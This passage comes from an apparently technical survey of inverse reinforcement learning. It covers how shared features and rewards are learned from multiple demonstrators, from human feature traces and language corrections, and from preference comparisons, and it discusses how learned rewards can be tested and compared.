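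How much may each demonstrator leave out? Tran and colleagues measure pooled coverage with the coefficient

c₀ = min over plausible errors Δ of Σ d_is ‖Δ_is‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where d_is is the share of the data that comes from demonstrator i in state s, and Δ_is is the error in that demonstrator's logits there. If c₀ is positive, no plausible error can hide entirely in places where the learner has no data. At a minimum, the demonstrators who visit each state must between them span all the directions in which loadings vary.

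The condition is demanding because of how Tran and colleagues define "plausible", although they call it mild. An error is plausible if the part that does not fit the shared patterns is at most three times as large as the part that does. With a single basis function, the condition fails if the states that some demonstrator never visits contain at least a tenth of the function's total squared size. An error confined to those states and shaped like the basis function there is then plausible, so c₀ is zero. In the laptop and phone example, the phone accounts for 80% of the squared size (16 out of 4 + 16), so the condition fails, even though the assumption of one pattern determines the missing logit. The paper's example of an allowed gap is a demonstrator with no preferences anywhere, who misses a state where the other demonstrator has none either.

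When c₀ is positive, the paper proves that with high probability the total error in the logits is at most of order

(1/c₀) √(m ν log(K + nk) / N)

for m basis functions, K demonstrators, n states, k actions and N recorded decisions. The factor ν is larger when the data come mostly from one demonstrator or one state. The loss from planning with the learned rewards in a new environment is proportional to this error, with a factor that depends on where the new policies go. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. The theorem assumes finitely many states, known dynamics and logits of exactly rank m.

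In simulations, the error varied with the amount of data and the number of states as the theorem predicted, but the theorem doesn't show how much data a learner needs in practice. In the paper's example with two demonstrators, two states and two actions, and with logits no larger than 1, the constants in the error bound would keep it above 1 until the learner had seen several trillion decisions.

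### Shared choices instead of shared rewards

The rank argument assumes that the rewards share features. Tran and colleagues instead assume that the logits do, and they acknowledge in a footnote that shared reward features do not imply shared logit features.

Suppose the two rooms have a single feature, which equals 1 for moving from room 1 to room 2 and 0 otherwise. A demonstrator who earns 2 for this move has logits for choosing room 2 of 1.41 in room 1 and −0.59 in room 2. If logits scaled with reward, a demonstrator who earns 4 would have logits of 2.81 and −1.19, but the actual values are 2.73 and −1.27. The rewards therefore have rank 1 and the logits have rank 2, although a single pattern fits the logits closely. The ranks differ because logits are differences in the soft value Q, which depends on how a demonstrator plans to act later as well as on the weights. The basis functions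 therefore resemble successor features more than φ.

Tran and colleagues give two reasons for their choice. First, recovering a normalised reward is a linear operation on the log-probabilities, plus a constant, which makes it possible to convert basis functions instead of demonstrators. Second, the learner can observe choices, so it can check the assumption by varying the number of basis functions. The true rewards in their experiments always had four features. Accuracy stopped improving at four basis functions in one environment but kept improving beyond four in the other two, which suggests that the logits there had a higher rank.

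In an earlier theoretical paper, *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2020) also learn a shared representation from several experts. They nest two optimisations. The inner one fits each expert's own parameters for a given representation, and the outer one looks for the representation that makes these fits work best. They prove that sharing the representation can reduce the amount of data that imitation requires, whether the learner sees the experts' actions or only their states. Because the result concerns imitation, it provides no reward for planning under new dynamics. Tran and colleagues recover such a reward, but they have to assume a normalisation.

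The implementation omits the normalising term that must be subtracted from each state's logits to give log-probabilities, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. This term equals minus the log-probability of the reference action. It is not a weighted sum of basis functions, so including it would again require one conversion per demonstrator.

The shortcut is harmless when the demonstrator chooses the reference action about equally often in every state. In the two-room example, the demonstrator with reward 3E − C has an 8% chance of choosing room 1 when in room 1, but only a 1% chance when in room 2. The correct normalised reward for this demonstrator is (−1, 1, −2, 2). If going to room 1 is the reference action, the shortcut gives (−1.48, 1.48, −2.48, 2.48) even with unlimited data, and an agent that plans with this reward moves from room 1 to room 2 about 97% of the time instead of 92%.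 If going to room 2 is the reference action, the shortcut gives (−0.98, 0.98, −1.98, 1.98), which is almost correct.

In practice the shortcut made little difference. Tran and colleagues compared it with the exact calculation in 12 settings. Each did better in five, and the other two showed no clear difference.

### What pooling recovered

Tran and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In FourRooms, agents collect coloured objects on a grid. In Highway, drivers differ in how they value speed, following distance, lane changes and avoiding collisions. In RecSim, users of a recommender system click on items and lose interest in a topic after a certain number of clicks. They compared the method with baselines that included classify-then-regress and IQ-Learn, both applied to each demonstrator separately, and a method that sorts demonstrators into four clusters and learns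 a reward for each cluster.

The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards with 128 demonstrators. For each demonstrator, it covers only states that others visited but that demonstrator did not.

| Environment | Decisions per demonstrator | Shared basis | Classify-then-regress | IQ-Learn | Four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.82 |
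| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| FourRooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The shared basis helps most in RecSim, where users lose interest in a topic before they reach many of the states that others visit. On Highway, clustering does about as well as the shared basis, and in a related test with 10,000 decisions per driver, the separate fits did almost as well. The correlations in FourRooms are still modest. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards the same way as the learned ones before comparing them, so the table measures the gain in coverage but not whether pooling resolves shaping.

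They also tested whether the gain comes from the kind of coverage their theory describes. For selected states, they deleted data from the demonstrators who contributed most to one direction of the loadings. In control states, they deleted equally many observations without regard to direction. The error in the targeted direction grew steadily as they deleted more data, and the excess error over the control states was concentrated in that direction. A learner therefore needs demonstrators with different goals to visit each state, and a large number of visits cannot make up for a lack of such variety.

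The transfer test used only RecSim. The recommender showed users less of their favourite topic, which pushed them into states they had rarely visited. Tran and colleagues then planned with each learned reward under the new dynamics and compared the return with the best possible. For every additional 10% of time spent in states the user had not visited, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for IQ-Learn and 18 for the separate fits. The return with the shared basis showed no clear trend (a rise of 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3). This is good evidence that pooling helps under one kind of change. The other two environments did not allow a comparable test, because ordinary driving and collecting already exposed the features that mattered.

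The method's computing time grew with the number of demonstrators to the power 0.21, so it took about 1.8 times as long with 128 demonstrators as with 8, while the separate fits took roughly 16 times as long. With 128 demonstrators, the method was 13 times faster than the classify-then-regress method on Highway, 6 times faster in FourRooms and 4 times faster in RecSim.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing the learned features themselves, Tran and colleagues learned the basis functions from one group of demonstrators, froze them, and fitted only the loadings of new demonstrators. Enlarging the first group from 8 to 128 raised the correlation for the new demonstrators by about 0.15. BASIS benefited similarly from practice tasks, but it needed the rewards for those tasks, whereas here the learner had only other demonstrators' choices. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the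 paper leaves tests on real behaviour to future work.

### Demonstrations without labels

A collection of demonstrations may not record who made each one or what they wanted. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) introduces a method called PEMIRL for this case. One network infers from each demonstration a context vector z that describes the demonstrator's goal. A second network computes the reward f(s,a,z), and a policy that also receives z learns to maximize it. Training otherwise follows adversarial IRL.

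So far, the reward network could ignore z and fit one compromise reward to all the demonstrators. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a term for the mutual information between z and the trajectories that the reward produces. In practice, the inference network must recover z from the policy's behaviour, which is possible only if different values of z lead to different behaviour. After training, the learner infers z from a single demonstration of a new task and uses f(s,a,z) as the reward. Yu and colleagues report that this worked on simulated continuous control tasks, including a maze and a robot arm that pushes objects. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations, where each agent's reward also depends on how the others are distributed.

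However, because f can be any function of z, the rank argument no longer applies, and any invertible transformation of z, linear or not, can describe the same rewards. The mutual information term ensures that z affects behaviour, but it does not separate a dislike of laptops from a dislike of phones if the two always occur together. The method also has to act in the environment during training, which Tran and colleagues give as their reason for leaving it out of their comparison.

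### Goals that the learner sets itself

An agent can also generate diverse goals itself. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) analyses an agent that does this without demonstrations or external rewards. Each goal, or skill, is a random direction u in feature space. The agent receives a reward of u·(φ(s') − φ(s)) for each step from s to s', so it learns to move in that direction. At the same time, it trains φ so that two consecutive observations reveal which skill it was following.

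Under certain assumptions, the learned features provably equal the true state up to a linear map, so the remaining ambiguity is feature mixing. One assumption is that the skills span the whole space, much as W must have rank d. Experiments with a simulated four-legged robot are consistent with this result. When the agent used only a small fixed set of skills, it explored less of the environment, and a linear map from its features predicted the true state less well.

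It is harder to accept the assumptions that the true state changes by the same distance at every step and moves equally often in all directions. Reizinger and colleagues cite earlier measurements as support, but these were of the learned features rather than the true state. In most of the experiments, the network received the true state as input, so it could have scored perfectly by copying it. In the one test with camera images, the features predicted the state well, but changes in the features matched changes in the state only moderately.

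The result covers only part of the IRL problem, because a linear reward may need features that are not linear in the state, such as the distance to the laptop. This agent also knows the goal behind every trajectory, unlike a learner that watches other people.

### What the demonstrators must have in common

Pooling assumes that the demonstrators act under the same dynamics, respond to the same features, and differ only in their reward weights. A driver with worn brakes keeps a longer distance because the car takes longer to stop, but a learner that pools this driver with others will attribute the distance to a preference.

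If some demonstrators choose more noisily than others, this only rescales rows of W, because extra noise is equivalent to smaller weights. Differences in patience are more harmful. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ but demonstrator i uses γ_i, the inferred reward contains an extra term (γ_i − γ)E[V_i(s')], up to shaping. This term depends on the demonstrator's whole plan, so demonstrators who differ in patience can seem to care about additional features.

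The method of Tran and colleagues also requires every demonstrator's true reward to satisfy the same normalisation, which fixes the average reward over actions in each state. This is a stronger assumption for a group than for one person. If rewards depend only on the state, that average is the reward itself, so all the demonstrators must have the same reward. The assumption therefore fails for people who like different places regardless of what they do there.

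One such case is a demonstrator in the two rooms who earns 2 for each step that starts in room 2. At γ = 0.5, making rewards average zero in each room turns this reward into 1 for entering room 2, up to a constant. The learner's predictions are then wrong at any other discount factor, and more demonstrators in the same environment would not correct the error. Tran and colleagues propose relaxing the shared normalisation as a next step.

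## Can people teach the features directly?

Comparing demonstrators is of little use to a robot with a single owner, but the owner often knows which features matter, and the robot can ask. Several methods therefore collect information about features separately from the demonstrations used to learn the reward weights.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) argues that demonstrations are a poor way to learn features because each one reflects the whole reward at once. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, but they might also like curved movements or care only that the cup stays upright. Ruling out the other explanations takes many varied demonstrations, while a robot that already has the feature "distance to the laptop" might need only one.

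Asking people to label each state with the feature's value would not work well either, because a network would need a great many labels and people are unreliable at giving precise ones. They are better at showing where a feature is stronger or weaker.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, start with a robot that has some features and is already carrying out the task. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot has to decide whether to change its weights or learn a new feature. The 2022 version makes this decision by comparing the push a with a*, the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence in its features is proportional to

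1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height. A person pushes the arm sideways with a force of 10 newtons, which happens to lower the cup slightly. A downward push of 1 newton would have lowered it as much. The difference between the squared forces is 100 − 1 = 99, so the robot's confidence is low. If the person had pushed downwards with 10 newtons when 9.5 would have been enough, the difference would be about 10 and the confidence about ten times higher. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a feature.

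The person does this with feature traces. For the laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above it and then guide the hand away until the distance seems safe, repeating this in several directions and from several heights. The feature should get steadily weaker along each trace, so any two states on it form a training example. A trace of 31 states gives 465 such pairs. A small neural network learns the feature φ from these pairs by treating the probability that s ranks above s' as

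exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s'))

A second term in the loss pushes the feature's values at the start of all traces towards each other, and does the same for the values at the end. If a trace has to start where the feature is at only half its maximum strength, the person can tell the robot.

The robot then returns to the original push, works out how that push would have changed the rest of the planned path, and adjusts the new feature's weight accordingly. In an offline version, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches it features one by one and then gives a few demonstrations, and maximum entropy IRL fits the weights.

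Traces avoid several ambiguities of demonstrations. A person giving a trace is not planning ahead to collect reward, so potential shaping does not arise. Each feature has its own traces, which prevents mixing and collapse. Traces also cover states that a good demonstrator would avoid, such as those with the cup above the laptop.

However, a ranking does not determine how fast the feature should fall. Distance and squared distance rank states identically, but in a linear reward they trade off differently against other features. Traces also don't solve the coverage problem if the laptop never moves.

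### Traces compared with demonstrations

In the first experiments, a person familiar with the method taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Bobu and colleagues measured the errors in the learned features on 10,000 states drawn from the arm's whole reach. Four traces were enough to teach the height above the table and the distance to the laptop well. The hardest feature penalised passing above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. With ten traces, the network learned only the general shape of this feature.

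The network also learned poorly when its input contained both positions and orientations, because the two were correlated in the traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore trained each feature on either positions or orientations alone. This is a substantial limitation, since someone has to know in advance which kind of input the feature depends on.

They then compared the method with deep IRL on three tasks. In each, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The deep IRL network received the same two features and up to ten demonstrations, which contained more states than the traces did. With any amount of data, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one. Its error also fell with more traces, while deep IRL did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

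The reward learned from traces also led to better paths, but this advantage was much smaller relative to the variation in the results (an F statistic of 15, compared with 336 for the error in the reward). Paths are the fairer measure of usefulness, because the reward error includes many states that no sensible path would cross. Ten demonstrations are very few for a network that must find a feature among 27 position coordinates. The experiment therefore shows the value of telling the learner what matters, but it is weaker evidence of how the two algorithms would compare with plentiful data.

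Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The participants' features were much closer in quality to those of experts than to those of an untrained network. The gap to the experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. When combined with an expert's corrections, the participants' features gave better rewards than deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the physical arm. Bobu and colleagues describe the results with novice teachers as less clear in the offline version, where the person has to teach every feature.

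All the participants had a technical background, and some found it frustrating to move the arm with a mouse. The researchers also told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether someone correcting a robot can work out which feature it lacks.

### Asking which movements are alike

To give a trace, a person must be able to isolate one feature and vary it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a less demanding task, in which the robot shows three trajectories and the person picks the two that are most similar. The answers train a representation of the robot's behaviour, which the robot then uses to learn rewards for different people and tasks.

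For example, suppose two paths go around the laptop, one quickly and one slowly, while a third passes over it quickly. A person who groups the first two as more similar is treating whether a path crosses the laptop as more important than its speed. They do not have to name either feature. They also do not say which path is better, so the same representation could work for someone with the opposite preference.

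Similarity judgements could in principle leave less ambiguity than feature mixing does. If people judge similarity by distance in some feature space, enough answers should determine that space up to rotation, reflection, shifting and overall scale. Stretching one feature relative to the others would change which pair is closest in some questions. This is a deduction from the geometry and assumes people answer consistently.

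The main difficulty is that a difference can be easy to see but unimportant to the person. Someone might group trajectories by the height of the robot's elbow, which they do not care about, and overlook a small phone on the table that matters to them.

### Correcting the robot in words

A person who can name the feature can tell the robot what it is. ALGAE, a method from Peng and colleagues, uses a language model to propose a new feature when the existing ones do not explain what the person wants. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model, combining demonstrations with language to narrow down the possible rewards.

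ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which can also broaden or remove them. The user watches the robot and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, then considers three edits in order:

1. **Add.** If the current features do not cover the correction, the model names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
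2. **Generalise.** The model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens any feature that serves it. Distance to the laptop might become distance to electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** The model checks each feature in turn and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

Maximum entropy IRL then fits the weights to demonstrations.

In the first test, a robot had to avoid hazards, such as a hot stove, on a small grid. Each of the seven scenarios started with a faulty set of features and required a different combination of edits. The table shows the average reward, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. "Mask only" starts with an exhaustive list and removes features, and "one prompt" asks the language model for a complete new list in a single step.

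| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask only | One prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE and the mask-only method predictably scored poorly, because most scenarios require edits they cannot make. The comparison with a single prompt is more informative, because that method can make any edit. It still scored only 0.64 on the simplest scenario, so dividing the job into steps seems to help.

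The scenarios also show that the same correction can require different responses. In the kitchen version, the correction is always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." In one scenario the right response is to add the stove, and in another it is to add the stove and broaden it to all sources of heat. The language model has to infer which response is right from the scene or from common sense.

In separate tests, the language model made the wrong decision in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, it would handle about 83% of corrections without a mistake. FLEX's rewards were still nearly perfect, perhaps because the demonstrations can give an unnecessary feature a weight close to zero.

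### Five corrections in a row

The next test used a simulated robot arm and a sequence of five corrections, with the objects changing in between. One sequence concerned a full cup of coffee:

| Stage | Objects | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl |
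| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Phone only | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Broaden the laptop to electronics |

The user makes the first correction by mistake and does not really care about the bowl. At stage 4, a robot that knows only about the laptop also avoids the phone, because the two are in the same place. The robot behaves correctly despite having the wrong features, and nobody can see the error until the laptop is gone.

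Averaged over three such tasks, FLEX performed well on all five stages after only one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse with more corrections. In the coffee task, nobody has mentioned a phone after the first two corrections, so FLEX's early success on the phone must come from the language model's prediction that people who protect laptops also want to protect phones. That prediction was correct in this test but would be wrong for an owner with a waterproof phone who wants the shortest path. The paper acknowledges that FLEX handles widely shared preferences well and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

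Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method, giving five corrections to each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. Between FLEX and the mask-only method, only the difference in understanding intent was significant. When the researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence.

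The participants' task was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers had chosen the preference in advance, and participants could watch the robot's current path and the ideal path as often as they liked. They therefore only had to describe a visible difference, rather than discover a preference of their own. They also watched the robot in simulation, because some of the competing methods produced erratic movements.

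FLEX also assumes that a correction contains no information about the weights. This is false for a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", where the feature is already present and the user wants a larger weight. FLEX can learn the larger weight only from later demonstrations.

### Unimportant or merely neglected?

So far, the person has had to notice that something was wrong. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) want the robot to notice first. They worry that someone busy keeping a cup upright may let its distance from the laptop vary, even though they care about the laptop. Standard IRL would treat that variation as evidence that the laptop does not matter.

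They give each feature i an attention level β_i in addition to its weight w_i. The probability of a trajectory τ is then proportional to

exp(Σ β_i w_i f_i(τ))

where f_i(τ) is the feature's total along the trajectory. Attention and weight appear only as a product, so demonstrations cannot separate them. If β_i is zero, the person's behaviour is the same for every value of w_i.

The robot can still look for features worth asking about. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. For each remaining feature, the robot calculates how much the feature's total varies across the demonstrations, and compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who pursue or ignore the feature. It then considers every possible set of ignored features and picks the most probable one.

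However, low variation does not always mean that the person is attending to a feature. Merker and colleagues mention that a feature may also stay constant because the training situations never exercise it. If every demonstration starts and ends far from the laptop, the distance to it may vary very little. The test would then treat the laptop as well demonstrated, even though the person has shown nothing about it.

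Once the robot has found a neglected feature, it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When it fits the weights, it assumes high attention to that feature in the new demonstrations and low attention to the others. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee near a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five targeted ones. Asking about the features the test identified generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones, and did nearly as well as asking about the truly neglected features. Real people probably don't ignore a feature so completely, which may make neglect harder to detect.

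Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before demonstrating, participants either received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or were told which feature the robot was uncertain about. The table shows how much three further demonstrations changed the reward, on a scale whose full range is 1.

| Guidance | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
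| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Hearing the feature named | +0.021 |

The improvement is statistically significant but very small, and it depends on the assumptions about attention. Without those assumptions, the demonstrations from people who heard the feature named changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied the assumptions to all three groups of demonstrations, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by showing the learner what the person was attending to.

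Most participants given the explanation reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas those who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it was missing. But those given the explanation did not all interpret the request the same way. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept as far away as possible, while others came closer to show a safe working distance.

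The explanations did not significantly reduce reported workload. Five participants preferred them, and five preferred watching the robot. The study did not test the detection method, because the robot always named the correct feature. It also did not test the distinction between neglect and indifference, because the researchers had told participants to care about all four features. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all, which seems simpler than collecting more demonstrations.

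### Asking for a choice instead

A person who found a feature hard to demonstrate may find it just as hard the second time. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show two trajectories and ask which is better.

Earlier methods also combined demonstrations with such questions. They first estimate the weights from the demonstrations, then choose the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. This works badly for neglected features, because careless demonstrations can make the robot confident that a feature does not matter. The robot then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

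The follow-up uses the diagnosis from the earlier method to change the robot's initial beliefs about feature weights. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, treats every weight for a neglected feature as equally plausible, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when answering.

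In two simulated tasks, the new starting point improved the reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. If a well-demonstrated feature was misdiagnosed as neglected, the robot discarded good information and had to learn it again.

One drawback of telling the simulated person what to focus on was that, when one feature had been neglected, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. If the person compares paths only by their distance from the laptop, their answers show that further is better, but not how long a detour is worth making. A feature's weight expresses this kind of trade-off, so questions about that feature alone cannot determine the weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but leave this to future work.

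In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the new starting point and the explanations each improved the reward significantly, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload participants reported. The decline seen in simulation had not cancelled the benefit of explanations by the tenth question, possibly because real people find it harder than simulated ones to weigh four features at once. As before, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, and participants were told in advance what they should want.

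### What the person has to provide

Choosing between two trajectories takes less physical effort than guiding an arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, Merker and colleagues found an average physical demand of 3.8 for choices and 31.7 for the demonstrations in their earlier study. Overall workload was 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant, and it nearly disappeared when they left out physical demand. Different people took part in the two studies, so even the physical comparison is approximate.

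These figures do not show which method needs the least effort to reach a given reward. Teaching three features at ten traces each takes 30 traces, and the person must then provide demonstrations or corrections to learn the weights. A typed correction takes seconds, but FLEX also needs demonstrations. The question-based methods save effort partly because somebody has already supplied the list of features. They can reveal that a person neglected the laptop only if the laptop is on that list, and they cannot detect missing features.

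The methods also differ in what a person must be able to express. FLEX needs a feature that the person can describe and a program can compute from the robot's state. With feature traces, the person does not have to name the feature but must know how to make it stronger or weaker. Bobu and colleagues note that this may be impossible for something as abstract as comfort. Similarity questions suit such cases better because the person only has to recognise a difference.

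In all four user studies, the researchers told participants which feature to teach or what to want. The results show that people can teach a robot a feature once they know what the feature is. A real owner might feel uneasy about how the robot carries the cup without knowing whether the cause is its speed, the laptop, or how close it comes to their face.

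## Do jointly learned features and rewards hold up in new situations?

A robot that carries coffee well may still have learned the wrong reward, and even if its reward is right, its features may be wrong. Yet papers often treat good performance as evidence that the policy imitates the demonstrator and that both the reward and the features are right.

### Three claims and how to test them

In the two-room example, the true reward is again 3E − C, where E stands for entering room 2 and C for changing rooms. The table compares three learners that observed the demonstrator at γ = 0.5. The third and fourth columns give the predicted probability of moving from room 1 to room 2. The demonstrator makes this move with probability 92% at γ = 0.5 and 95% at γ = 0.9. The last two columns give the share of the variation in E and C across the four transitions that a linear fit to the learned features explains.

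| Learned features | Weights | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 | E explained | C explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E − C, C | 3, 2 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 3E − C | 1 | 92% | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Moving 1→2, moving 2→1 | 5, −7 | 92% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

All three learners imitate perfectly at γ = 0.5. The learner in the last row has the wrong reward, which shows only when the discount factor changes. The learner in the middle row has the right reward but has merged two features into one, and no change of environment would reveal this.

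The usual test is to run the learned policy in the original environment and measure its return under the true reward. This supports claims about the policy, but not about the learned features or reward.

To test the learned reward, a researcher can change the environment and train a new policy on that reward. Reusing the old policy would not isolate the reward's quality, because a policy can generalise badly even if its reward was right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

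If a learned reward passes the retraining test with a new discount factor, that is no evidence that it will pass with new dynamics. If it fails, the reward may be wrong, or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to optimise a good reward. Comparing the failed policy with a policy trained on the true reward can help identify the cause. If the failed policy scores higher under the learned reward, the reward is at fault.

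The linear fit tests the features while allowing for feature mixing, which demonstrations cannot resolve anyway. It needs to run in both directions. Predicting the true features from the learned ones shows whether the learned features are missing anything, and predicting the learned features from the true ones shows whether they include anything irrelevant. A high score for one feature can mislead. The collapsed feature in the table explains 90% of the variation in E because E dominates the reward. A network can also score well by copying its input, so the raw state should serve as a baseline.

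All these tests require a known reward or known features, so in practice researchers run them in a simulator or on a task they designed. For a real person whose preferences are unknown, the main evidence is how well the learner predicts held-out behaviour.

### Distances between rewards

Retraining is slow and tests one change at a time. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one is quicker, but the numerical difference between them is a poor measure. Skalse and Abate point out that this difference can be large between a reward and a large multiple of it, which rank all policies identically, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders.

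Their STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") avoid this in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and average over outcomes. One way is to fix any policy and replace each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

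In the two-room example, if the agent chooses at random, the true reward makes going to room 2 worth 2 more than going to room 1 when the agent is in room 1, and 4 more when it is in room 2, at both discount factors. The reward in the last row of the table gives the same differences at γ = 0.5, so its distance from the true reward is zero. At γ = 0.9, its differences become −0.4 and 1.6, while the true reward's remain 2 and 4. The distance is then 0.35, calculated by scaling each pair to length 1 and halving the distance between them so that the maximum is 1.

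Skalse and Abate prove that such a distance limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let J be a policy's value under the true reward. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (J_max − J_min) · d

where d is the distance between the rewards, J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest values any policy can have, and U is a constant. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for the worst pair of policies. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

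EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison), an earlier metric, ignores the dynamics. It comes with a bound on the loss, but Skalse and Abate describe its guarantees as much weaker. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), also an earlier metric, takes some account of the dynamics, but the paper that introduced it does not prove such a bound.

A STARC distance applies to one set of dynamics and one discount factor, which is why the same reward had values of 0 and 0.35. To support a claim about transfer, researchers have to compute the distance for the environment where the robot will use the reward. Two rewards at a distance of zero can still differ in scale, and a soft-optimal agent behaves more randomly when its reward is scaled down.

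### Rewards that fit the data but fail in use

The clearest experiments on wrong rewards are in preference learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict which of two simulated trajectories has the higher true reward, then trained policies on the learned rewards. The tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons, and its input contained everything needed to compute the true reward.

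| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were at fault. In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the second policy was much more successful. In Feeding, for example, the scores were 277 and 124.

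The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward does not depend on how fast the joints turn, but speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward included a small false bonus for speed. This bonus became large when the robot spun far faster than it had in the training data.

Feeding failed in a different way, because the network built the wrong feature from a relevant input. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon there over feeding the person.

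Tien and colleagues then varied the setup to look for causes. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance in Reacher, which fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs that remained. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was a relevant one. In a separate Feeding test, hiding the food from the reward network cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time. With all relevant inputs visible, the success rate was 97% in this test but 60% in the table, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the training setup.

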